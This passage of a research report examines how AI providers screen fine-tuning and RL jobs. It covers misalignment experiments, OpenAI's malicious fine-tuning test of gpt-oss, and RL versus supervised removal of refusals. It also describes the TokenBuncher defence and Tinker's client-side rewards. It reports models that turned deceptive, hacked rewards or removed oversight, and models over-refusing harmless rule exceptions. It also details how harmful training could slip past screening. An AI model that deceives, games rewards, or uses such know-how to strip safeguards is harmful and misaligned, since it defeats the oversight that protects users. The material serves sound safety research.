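Outside researchers have sometimes received access beyond the standard service. Dubiński and colleagues thank OpenAI for "access to finetuning without safety filters" through its Researcher Access Program. Some of their training data, such as deliberately harmful recipes, might well have failed an ordinary content check. Their acknowledgement shows that OpenAI was able and willing to switch off at least some filters for a particular team. It doesn't state the conditions, and the paper's experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have done the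 same for RL.

In the clearest case of refusal, a provider rejected training data from research with no harmful aim. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, wanted models to apply rules as flexibly as people do. For example, most people would buy a friend flour that costs one cent more than the friend's limit, but language models generally refused. The team collected people's decisions and explanations in ten such scenarios to use as training data. Google accepted the training sets for all ten scenarios, but OpenAI accepted only four or five and did not identify the examples that caused the rejections.

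The team could still show that training helped GPT-4o, but only on about half of the planned scenarios. One of the missing scenarios was about whether to run a red light to help somebody who had fainted. An automatic filter might classify that as encouragement to break the law, though this is a guess.

Checks can also affect a study after training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* was written by researchers at Canada's National Research Council on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. While they were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because of ten test questions about promoting political beliefs. The researchers could not resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those questions and continued with the other 430.

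In the same study, fine-tuning on ordinary data made the open-weight models more harmful, but GPT-4o-mini became less harmful. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added safety measures during training or use. They welcomed this as responsible behaviour, but it meant that they could say little about what fine-tuning itself had done to the model.

Customers outside research have reported similar trouble, though the two examples here are single, unverified complaints. If Microsoft finds enough harmful content in the training data, it stops the fine-tuning job, names the categories involved and does not charge for the job. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, Ayala (2025) reported that this check rejected violent examples her organisation needed for a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the filters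 on a finished model's answers, but that permission did not cover training data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the safety tests after training on data that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had since released a fix.

Little evidence of blocked research has therefore come to light. None of these cases involves a provider refusing to train or release a model organism. Researchers seldom write papers about projects they had to abandon, so such refusals may have gone unreported.

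### How the experiments would fare against OpenAI's checks

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists the same 13 safety categories as its RL guide, so the four experiments and OpenAI's second test of reward hacking can all be compared with one list. OpenAI has not published its test questions or pass thresholds, and the results below are predictions.

| Experiment | Training files | Finished model |
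|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rewarded, safety-trained o3-mini | Probably pass | Uncertain |
| Wrong answers rewarded, helpful-only o3-mini | Probably pass | Probably fail |
| Cheating on programming tasks at OpenAI | Probably pass | Probably pass |
| Reward hacking at Anthropic, before safety training | Probably pass | Uncertain |
| Reward hacking at Anthropic, after safety training | Probably pass | Probably pass |
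| Insecure code, GPT-4o | Probably pass | Uncertain, could well fail |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Probably pass | Uncertain |

Provider screening would probably flag little in the training files. In the RL experiments, the files would contain questions or tasks but no bad answers. Insecure code is bad content, but filters for hatred, violence or sexual material aren't built to flag it. Wang and colleagues warn that wrong but innocent-looking training data could get past safeguards designed to catch malicious data.

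In OpenAI's experiment with wrong answers, the purpose of the training would have been easiest to detect in the grader. Its instructions had to tell another model to prefer inaccurate answers, which a human reviewer would notice quickly if OpenAI reviewed graders.

The finished model's screening result would depend on how it misbehaved. In their supervised experiments, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on wrong advice were more likely to give harmful advice, which could count as a failure in categories such as "illicit" or "self-harm/instructions". Models trained on insecure code more often talked about wanting control or violating people's privacy, which the list covers less well. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment overall than training on obviously wrong advice, but the resulting models were less likely to recommend illegal actions.

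The insecure-code experiment is a partial check on these predictions. Betley and colleagues questioned their trained GPT-4o, so OpenAI must have let them use it. Either the model passed the tests of the time, OpenAI waived them, or OpenAI did not yet apply them in their present form. The 2026 acknowledgement covers the later paper, so it does not show which of these happened with the first.

After safety training, Anthropic's models behaved well in conversations but misbehaved in agentic tasks. They would probably have passed a test based on conversations.

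### What a content filter stops and what it misses

Some model organisms, such as helpful-only models, will fail any reasonable safety test. They can harm people even if the researcher means well, particularly if others gain access to them, so providers have good reason to block them by default.

The same test misses other bad behaviour. OpenAI's cheating model became more deceptive and more willing to remove oversight, yet scored 0% on a test designed to find misalignment. A filter that looks for forbidden content would be even less likely to catch it. Harmless training data can also produce a few misaligned answers, as it did in the models trained on unusual tastes, and stricter data screening would not prevent this.

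Conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only in certain contexts, also makes screening harder. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them again on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. GPT-4o then looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but when the prompts resembled coding tasks, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that context. The difference was much greater in another experiment, which mixed the insecure code and ordinary conversations in the same training data. Some GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions and more than 20% of the time in the coding context. A provider that had not seen the training data would have had little idea which contexts to test.

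Customers who misuse fine-tuning would not necessarily gain much from this kind of misbehaviour. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money, which is of little use to a criminal. The people most at risk are those who use a product without knowing that its model is misaligned, such as somebody asking about a medical problem. A subtly wrong answer may be worse for them than an openly malicious one, because they are less likely to notice it.

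A provider that added tests for deception and cheating would protect users better but block more model organisms. Checking the reward function would have a similar effect, because a grader that rewards wrong answers looks much the same whether a researcher or an attacker wrote it. Better screening therefore makes exemptions more important. OpenAI's arrangement with Dubiński and colleagues is one example of an exemption, but other researchers can learn little from it about how to get one.

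### Whether open-weight models can serve instead

One reply is that researchers can train open-weight models instead of closed ones. No provider has to approve the data or the finished model, and researchers can examine the model's internal activity. They can also keep the weights, so other teams can repeat the work years later. The Canadian researchers recommend open models for systematic safety research because a provider's hidden measures cannot affect the results.

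Researchers in this field have already learned a good deal from open-weight models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Turner's team also found emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights. Dubiński and colleagues repeated several of their GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 experiments on DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found conditional misalignment. A closed model often adds little to research on whether an effect can occur or how it works inside a model.

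However, results do not always carry over from one model to another. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley's team saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the versions specialised for code. A researcher who tested only the general versions might have concluded that the effect did not exist.

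Another closed model may be no better a substitute than an open-weight one. The teaching examples produced a rate of 0.3% in one of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and 7.1% in the other, although both models come from the same company. Dubiński and colleagues also found that training on a model's own answers helped some models and not others. An experiment on an open-weight model can suggest what to look for in Claude or GPT, but it can't establish the rate in those models.

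RL may make this problem worse. If Wang and colleagues are right that a model's initial behaviour matters more in RL, the outcome depends heavily on the model's earlier safety training. Developers of closed models do that training themselves and do not release the resulting weights, so researchers would have to use an open-weight model with different safety training, which would be a poor guide to how well a particular closed model resists a bad reward function. Experiments on open-weight models also cannot show whether a provider's screening works, because that requires sending training jobs through the provider's own service.

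The Canadian researchers acknowledge that relying on open models could become a problem if they fall far behind closed ones in performance. Much of the concern about reward hacking is about capable models finding ways to cheat that weaker models would miss. If the strongest models are closed, outsiders who want to study how they cheat need either reward access or the developer's own account.

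## OpenAI's test of how dangerous training could make gpt-oss

The experiments described so far show that training can make a model behave worse, but they provide little evidence about whether someone with reward access could make a model more capable of something dangerous, such as planning a biological attack. OpenAI investigated this in 2025, before it released its open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and three colleagues used RL to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how capable it had become. They called the method malicious fine-tuning and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

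OpenAI did not release the trained models. On average they remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and this finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss on 5 August 2025.

### Why OpenAI tested a model it would not release

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had estimated misuse risk by checking how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version. A determined attacker can download the weights and train the model to stop refusing. They therefore wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss.

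OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good RL software, a computing budget of millions of dollars and the ability to collect training material in the dangerous field. It also assumed the attacker could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch, since building gpt-oss had taken 2.1 million hours of processor time. OpenAI used its own best RL methods in the test, so most real attackers would probably achieve less.

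Testing against such a strong attacker makes sense for an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. A customer with reward access to a closed model can't do this as easily, because the provider keeps the trained weights.

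The team also separated refusals from capability. A model can score low on dangerous questions because it refuses to answer or because it doesn't know the answers. OpenAI therefore made one version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests (nearly 0%) but kept its general abilities. Other versions received extra training in biology or cybersecurity. By comparing the versions, the team could tell how much of the danger was already in the model and how much the extra training had added.

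### The biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests. One covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. Another consisted of long-form questions about creating a biological threat. In the other two, the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. One used published procedures, and the other used procedures that scientists had written for the test.

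The model scores below come from an online summary of the study, which gives the values from its charts. The expert marks come from OpenAI.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | Published procedures | Unpublished procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss with its refusals | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Refusals removed, with web browsing | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
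| The same, with extra biology training | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| Best score among three other open-weight models | 74.6% | 76.8% | 23.8% | 18.4% |
| o3 without refusals, with web browsing | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Expert mark | 80% | 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

Removing refusals made by far the largest difference. The original model scored 0% on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, and 62.5% once it answered. The extra biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, depending on the test. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and using a browser.

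The fully trained model scored well below the expert mark and clearly below o3 on both tests of laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had tried to improve this skill in particular. The two models scored close together on tacit knowledge, but it is less certain which did better. The trained model is one point ahead of o3 in the study's text but 1.2 points behind in the chart values, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also ranks o3 first.

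SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the trained versions performed about as well as o3. Extra training didn't help on every test. On virology troubleshooting, the version that had only lost its refusals scored 42.2%, while the fully trained one scored 36.4%. That test had only 101 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

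### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. The team trained gpt-oss on easier challenges and tested it on professional ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and was still three percentage points below o3's.

In a harder test, models had to plan and carry out multi-step attacks in five simulated computer networks. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

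The original gpt-oss had never refused these cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Browsing rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already used a great deal of RL to improve such skills before the experiment, so the team was not surprised that more training in cybersecurity added little. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and other techniques, none of which added more than four percentage points.

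An attacker could instead let the model try each challenge many times. The team estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. A well-funded group searching public code for weaknesses might accept that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably would not.

### What OpenAI concluded about the risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a level called "High" for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after the harmful training.

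The test is fairly indirect evidence about real attacks. Nobody measured whether novices did better with the trained model, and most of the test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have found the model's full ability, because their training material was limited and their supporting software was simple.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three strong open-weight models from Chinese developers, to judge how much its release would add to what anyone could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of these models was already at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

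The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, since OpenAI did not give the other models harmful training or the same browsing tools. However, Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn that each release may look acceptable compared with the last while the total risk keeps growing.

### What outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added the test of unpublished procedures and reported refusals separately from other failures.

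OpenAI rejected three recommendations the reviewers had marked as urgent. It declined to repeat every test with stronger supporting software because it expected little improvement. It also declined to compare refusals in open and closed models because its closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions. One reviewer wanted to drop the test of published procedures because it was an imperfect measure of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept the test, saying it provided a safety signal the other tests did not.

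In earlier biology evaluations, o3 had beaten the expert mark on every test except the one on published procedures, so that test seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High (METR, 2025). METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for that decision. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can see that the trained gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, but not how close either model came to High.

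The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review did not cover an organisation with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology company that retrained the model extensively and then published the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

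METR was still reasonably satisfied with the response to its six most urgent recommendations. It counts five as implemented and the sixth, on the criteria for High, as partly addressed.

### Similar tests in 2026

Thinking Machines ran a narrower test before releasing its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyber tasks and on tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company found that the retrained versions offered no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

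Neither that post nor Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for these versions, so outsiders cannot check how close the comparison was. The company describes training that removed refusals, but no attempt like OpenAI's to add dangerous skills. Its result therefore shows what Inkling could already do, but not how much an attacker might teach it. Thinking Machines expects the balance of risks to change as its models approach the frontier.

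In their framework, Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call worst-case testing with harmful fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight releases. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, giving selected security partners access first and publishing the weights only after safety evaluations. In describing that release, they do not say whether the evaluations included harmful training.

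Under the same framework, developers can assess a closed model as they intend to run it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. That works if customers can only send requests to the model, but if they can also train it, a test of the standard version doesn't cover the trained versions they will use. A provider therefore has good reason to run a test like OpenAI's on a closed model before selling reward access to it.

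### Why the starting model matters

The gpt-oss study is most reassuring about o4-mini, the model in OpenAI's RL service. After the team removed both models' refusals, o4-mini and gpt-oss performed similarly on biology tests, although gpt-oss's initial training included only about half as much biology material. An attacker who removed o4-mini's refusals and got the model past OpenAI's checks would probably have had a model about as capable as gpt-oss in biology.

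The conclusion does not automatically apply to stronger models. When the study appeared, OpenAI was already treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The 2025 cybersecurity results are now well out of date. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model was at "Critical", the level above High. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called it its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

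What an attacker can obtain depends on both the model's existing ability and what the training adds. In OpenAI's test, gpt-oss started below High, and the extra training did not raise it to that level. An attacker who starts with a model already at Critical doesn't need to add any ability, only to remove the refusals while leaving the model's skills intact. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center similarly says that capability sets the upper limit of the threat and that, within that limit, the most important factor is which requests the model will carry out.

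A stronger starting model can also make RL more effective at teaching new skills, because it produces more of the successful rollouts that RL needs. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p and writes 64 independent rollouts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^64

If p is 0, no group contains a success. About 6% of groups contain at least one success when p is 0.1%, about 47% when p is 1%, and nearly all when p is 10%. Two models that both score poorly on an ordinary test can therefore produce very different numbers of successes for RL to reinforce.

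Without hints, every model scored 0% on the simulated networks. If the true success rate was also close to zero, direct RL on those tasks would have had little or nothing to reinforce. But OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 30 about one time in five. A score of 0% therefore doesn't show that RL would have nothing to reinforce.

It's hard to predict how much RL would add to a current frontier model. The gains could be larger than they were for gpt-oss, because a frontier model would succeed at more of the difficult tasks before the added training. But its developer has probably already used RL extensively to improve the same skills, which OpenAI gave as a reason for the small gains in its experiment.

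A customer would also face the provider's controls, which OpenAI's imaginary attacker did not. Thinking Machines therefore judges fine-tuning services riskier than ordinary access to a model but less risky than releasing its weights. If a model is already dangerous, the most urgent task for those controls is to keep it from losing its refusals, which usually takes much less training than learning a new skill.

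## Reinforcement learning compared with example-based training as a way to remove safeguards

Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with supervised fine-tuning on ten examples, so an attacker does not need RL for this. A provider that already sells supervised fine-tuning still has to judge whether adding RL would make the risk much worse. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods by training the same models each way with roughly equal computing time. The RL-trained models were somewhat more harmful, and their other abilities suffered far less damage.

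The team then built TokenBuncher, a defence that alters a model before anyone else can train it. They first posted the study in August 2025, and ACM CCS, a computer security conference, accepted it for 2026.

### The comparison

The main experiments used three small open-weight models: Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with seven billion, and Ministral with eight billion. For supervised fine-tuning, the team paired harmful requests with harmful answers. For RL, they used only the requests, and a separate model scored the answers that the model in training produced. The RL runs used group relative policy optimization, the method from *DeepSeekMath*, and took 1.3 to 1.8 processor-hours each, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 for the supervised runs.

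The harmful score is the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful, across two public sets of harmful requests. The researchers measured general ability with tests of school mathematics, competition mathematics and general knowledge. For each measure, the table gives the average across its tests, using results from the study's first version. The two supervised runs differ in how much each training step could change the weights.

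| Model | Outcome | Before training | Supervised, gentler | Supervised, stronger | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Harmful score | 12% | 52% | 54% | 59% |
| | General ability | 64% | 54% | 43% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Harmful score | 7% | 54% | 54% | 62% |
| | General ability | 72% | 54% | 53% | 73% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | Harmful score | 21% | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| | General ability | 56% | 54% | 46% | 57% |

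RL beat the stronger supervised run by 5 to 14 points on refusals. That difference is modest, since both methods turned models that usually refused into models that usually complied. The difference in general ability is more striking. The stronger supervised runs lowered the models' original scores by about a quarter on average, while RL lowered them by almost nothing. In the later version, Feng and colleagues compare RL with the middle of three supervised settings and report an average advantage for RL of 25.2% on ordinary tasks.

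The damage varied by model and skill. Even with gentler supervised training, the larger Qwen model's score fell from 89% to 49% in school mathematics but by only one point in general knowledge. Under stronger training, Ministral kept its school mathematics score but lost almost half its general-knowledge score.

Other work has also found RL effective at removing refusals, including Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss.

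### The hazardous-knowledge test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a multiple-choice test of risky knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Many of its questions could come from an ordinary specialist course, so a safety-trained model is unlikely to refuse them. A high score shows that the model has this knowledge, but not that it would help someone with bad intentions.

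Feng and colleagues therefore had another language model rewrite the questions so that the person asking states a malicious purpose. The correct answers stayed the same. They kept only the rewritten questions that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, and named the new test WMDP-evil. To score well on it, a model has to know the answers and be willing to give them.

Before any harmful training, the three models scored between 15% and 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, presumably because they refused so often. After RL with the group method, they scored 50%, 65% and 50%. On average, RL beat supervised fine-tuning by 50.1%. This is a relative gain, so scoring 60% instead of 40% would count as a 50% gain. The gains for the individual models were about 18%, 25% and 107%, so one model accounts for most of the average.

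Much of the rise on WMDP-evil probably came from greater willingness to answer rather than new knowledge. The larger Qwen model could already answer 73% of the original biology questions, 52% of the chemistry questions and 50% of the cybersecurity questions, so it did not have to learn much to go from 15% to 65% on the rewritten test.

The study's first version gives a better measure of learning. The team trained that model on some of the original questions, along with the harmful requests, and tested it on the rest. RL raised its scores to 78%, 62% and 67%. With supervised fine-tuning, the changes ranged from a loss of almost six points to a gain of less than three. RL's 17-point gain in cybersecurity is substantial for a small model, though part of it may come from learning how to handle multiple-choice questions. As with gpt-oss, more of the danger seems to come from lost refusals than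 from added skill.

### Why RL does less damage

Suppose a model refuses a request in 98 of 100 rollouts and answers it in the other two. RL makes answers like those two more common, and they are already in the model's own style. Supervised examples come from another source, so the model also learns their style, length and perhaps poor reasoning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this effect with harmless training in *RL's Razor*. They taught a three-billion-weight Qwen model mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured how much of its earlier ability it lost. RL again did less damage than example-based training. The best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, which measures how far training moved the probabilities of different answers. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment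 and 71% in the language models.

RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might account for this. The model learns from its own answers, and it also learns from bad ones, which get negative advantages. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot roughly as little as it did under full RL. Training a model on outside answers, including wrong ones to avoid, didn't have the same benefit.

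The advantage therefore doesn't come from RL itself. Shenfeld and colleagues also did supervised fine-tuning on answers from an RL-trained model, and it preserved earlier abilities about as well as RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a similar experiment with only slightly more forgetting than under RL. The 25.2% figure thus depends partly on the example answers Feng's team used, and a provider shouldn't count on supervised attacks leaving a model too damaged to be useful. Nobody has established that the same pattern holds in frontier models, which Shenfeld and colleagues list as an open question.

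### How TokenBuncher works

In RL, a model learns nothing from a prompt whose rollouts all get the same score. TokenBuncher is meant to create this situation for harmful requests by making the model's refusals almost certain.

The defence measures variety by entropy. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. TokenBuncher calculates it for each token and averages the results over the answer. A simpler example is a model with only four possible answers to a harmful request, one of which is a refusal. If the model refuses 70% of the time and gives each of the other answers 10% of the time, its entropy is 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, using natural logarithms.

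| Model | Refusal | Each of three other answers | Entropy | Chance that four rollouts are all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 70% | 10% | 0.94 | 24% |
| After the defence | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.02 | 98.8% |

Before the defence, about three groups in four contain an answer that harmful training could reinforce. Afterwards only about one in 80 does.

Feng and colleagues also prove that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of a training update, is at most a constant times the square root of the entropy. In the example, entropy falls by a factor of about 40, so this limit falls by a factor of about six. The proof applies only while the model is close to its starting point. It explains why an attack would start slowly, but it doesn't rule out eventual success.

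Research on ordinary RL gives this explanation some support. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites work showing that a collapse in entropy makes answers less varied and restricts further learning. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relationship between entropy and performance varies widely by task, so low entropy alone does not guarantee that a model will resist training.

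#### Training the defence

The developer has the model write several answers to each of many harmful requests, then uses RL to reward low entropy. Because the model has had safety training, its most likely answer is usually a refusal, and the reward makes that refusal even more likely. For ordinary requests, the developer penalises drift from the original model to keep the answers varied.

RL is important here because a simpler version without it failed. When the team lowered entropy directly, the smaller Qwen model's harmful score fell from 46% to 37% after one type of attack but rose from 48% to 50% after another. The model's entropy had not fallen enough on harmful requests outside the defender's own set, so it still produced some harmful rollouts, which the attack reinforced.

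A second weakness of lowering entropy is that it makes harmful tokens very unlikely but leaves their probabilities relative to each other much the same, so the model can recover its old ability if an attacker weakens the refusal. TokenBuncher therefore alternates the entropy training with steps that add random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens. The noise hardly affects normal answers because the model almost never uses those tokens. An attack that makes them more likely also amplifies the noise, and the model begins to produce gibberish.

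The noise was essential. Without it, the larger Qwen model kept most of its refusals under an ordinary RL attack but still scored 47% on WMDP-evil, compared with 8% when the noise was included. Under an attack meant to reverse the entropy training, the version without noise reached a harmful score of 72% on one test, while the full version stayed below 2%.

### What the defence achieved and what it cost

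The team attacked the three protected models with four RL methods, including the group method. They report that the defence reduced the harmful score by 52.4% on average. Their detailed results imply a larger effect, from about 63% without the defence to under 1% with it. On WMDP-evil, no protected model scored above 11% after an attack.

They also tested four earlier defences, all developed against supervised attacks, and none lasted more than 50 training steps of RL. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that, across the field, further training has repeatedly undone safeguards within dozens of steps, even safeguards designed to resist it. That record is a reason to wait for independent attacks on TokenBuncher before relying on it.

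The harm to ordinary users was small. Scores on the three general-ability tests shifted by less than three points in either direction, and creative writing scores barely changed. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by about two to three percentage points. The earlier defences did much worse on this measure, and one left Ministral answering only 18% of such requests.

The protection was weaker when the attacker's requests differed greatly from those the defender had used, with the harmful score rising to about 14%. Adding some of the unfamiliar requests to the defence training brought the score back below 1%, but a developer has to anticipate them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that supervised attacks can still make a protected model produce harmful answers, though this weakens its abilities. They warn against treating the defence as a "silver bullet".

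### What this means for closed frontier models

TokenBuncher kept the harmful score at 0.3% or less after an attack on the largest model in the study, which had 14 billion weights. On a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the defence stopped RL from making the model more harmful, but the harmful score was about 12% both before and after the attack. This second result is arguably more relevant because today's strongest closed models also reason in writing, but it rests on one model and one RL method.

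Automatic judges produced nearly all the scores. The team tested versions of the classifier on 480 answers that people had labelled, and chose the one that agreed best with those labels. They also used different models to score rollouts and to test the results, because harmful RL can suffer from reward hacking. In extreme cases, a model learned to write answers that the scoring model rated highly but people considered harmless. A second judge rated how useful the answers would be, but no specialist checked whether the dangerous ones would work. Scores also depended on the test used, with the same RL-trained Qwen model getting a harmful score of 45% on one set of requests and 79% on the other.

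The attacks also faced no provider screening, and they would have been conspicuous on a service like OpenAI's. Unlike the files in most of the model-organism experiments, their training files contained openly harmful requests, which a content filter would probably flag. The finished models complied with so many forbidden requests that they would probably also have failed OpenAI's 13-category evaluation. An attacker who expected these checks would behave differently, and the study doesn't measure how well such an attacker would do. Experiments on Tinker, a commercial training service, come closer to a customer's situation.

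The comparison is strongest as evidence about what happens when provider checks miss harmful training. In that case, RL is likely to leave the attacker with a more capable model than ordinary supervised fine-tuning would. The difference matters most for a frontier model that already has dangerous abilities.

### What hardening would do to legitimate research

A provider could apply TokenBuncher to a closed model before opening it to customers. This would reduce the risk from harmful RL without requiring the provider to understand each customer's reward function. But the defence would apply to researchers and attackers alike, so it would prevent some useful experiments.

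A researcher could probably no longer use RL to make a helpful-only model, because the defence prevents the model from answering harmful requests. It would probably also rule out studies of how refusals break down during training. If a test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss were meant to measure how dangerous the original model could become, running it on a hardened model would give misleading results. The provider would have to run it on an unhardened copy.

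Researchers would also fail to build some model organisms with hidden behaviour, which they use to find out whether safety tests can detect a hidden trigger. Feng and colleagues tried to train a model to refuse harmful requests unless a particular signal appeared. The protected model did not learn this behaviour, and its harmful score stayed below 1%. Researchers might still be able to attach a trigger to something else, such as writing faulty code, but the study did not test this.

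The defence looks more promising in experiments on ordinary requests. After hardening the smaller Qwen model, the team gave it three kinds of harmless training: supervised fine-tuning on number puzzles, RL on school mathematics, and training on people's preferences between answers. The hardened model learned about as well as the unprotected one in the first two. The defence also survived all three kinds of training, as harmful scores were below 1% when the team attacked the model afterwards.

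That suggests researchers could still use RL to study cheating on programming tasks, bluffing about facts or flattering users. The prompts in such experiments are harmless, and the defence is meant to keep the model's answers to harmless prompts varied. But this is still a prediction, because none of the three training tasks rewarded bad behaviour.

Emergent misalignment would be harder to study in a hardened model. A researcher could reward wrong answers about car maintenance, and the model would probably learn to give them. But many tests for broader misalignment include questions that invite harmful advice, and the model might refuse those even if it had become misaligned in other areas, so a good score would partly reflect the hardening. The Canadian researchers had a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini. A provider could avoid much of this confusion by telling researchers that it had hardened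 the model and which kinds of request the hardening covered.

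## Tinker and a proposal to test the customer's reward function

TokenBuncher changes a model before customers train it. A provider could instead try to catch harmful training while it runs, but it would have to work out what the customer is rewarding. That is hard when the reward function stays on the customer's computer, as it does with Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab, which also developed Inkling.

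Tinker gives customers more control over RL than OpenAI's service did, and it is the closest working example of the access that safety researchers want on closed models. But it serves open-weight models, so a customer with enough computing power could do the same training without it. A provider of closed models could copy the design and would then have the same difficulty with screening.

### How customers train a model on Tinker

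Tinker's customers write and run the training program themselves, while Thinking Machines Lab's machines do the heavy computation. This differs from OpenAI's service, where customers handed over a prompt file and a grader and OpenAI ran the job. According to the *Tinker Documentation*, the customer's program can run on an ordinary computer and uses three main commands. "Sample" makes the model write an answer, "forward_backward" calculates how the weights should change, and "optim_step" makes the change.

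In an RL step, the customer's program asks for several rollouts, scores them on the customer's own machine and turns the scores into advantages. It then sends back three things for each token: the token itself, the probability the model gave it when writing, and its advantage. Tinker's basic RL method adjusts the weights to increase this sum over all the tokens:

(new probability / old probability) × advantage

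The calculation needs only the advantages, so the customer never has to send the reward function.

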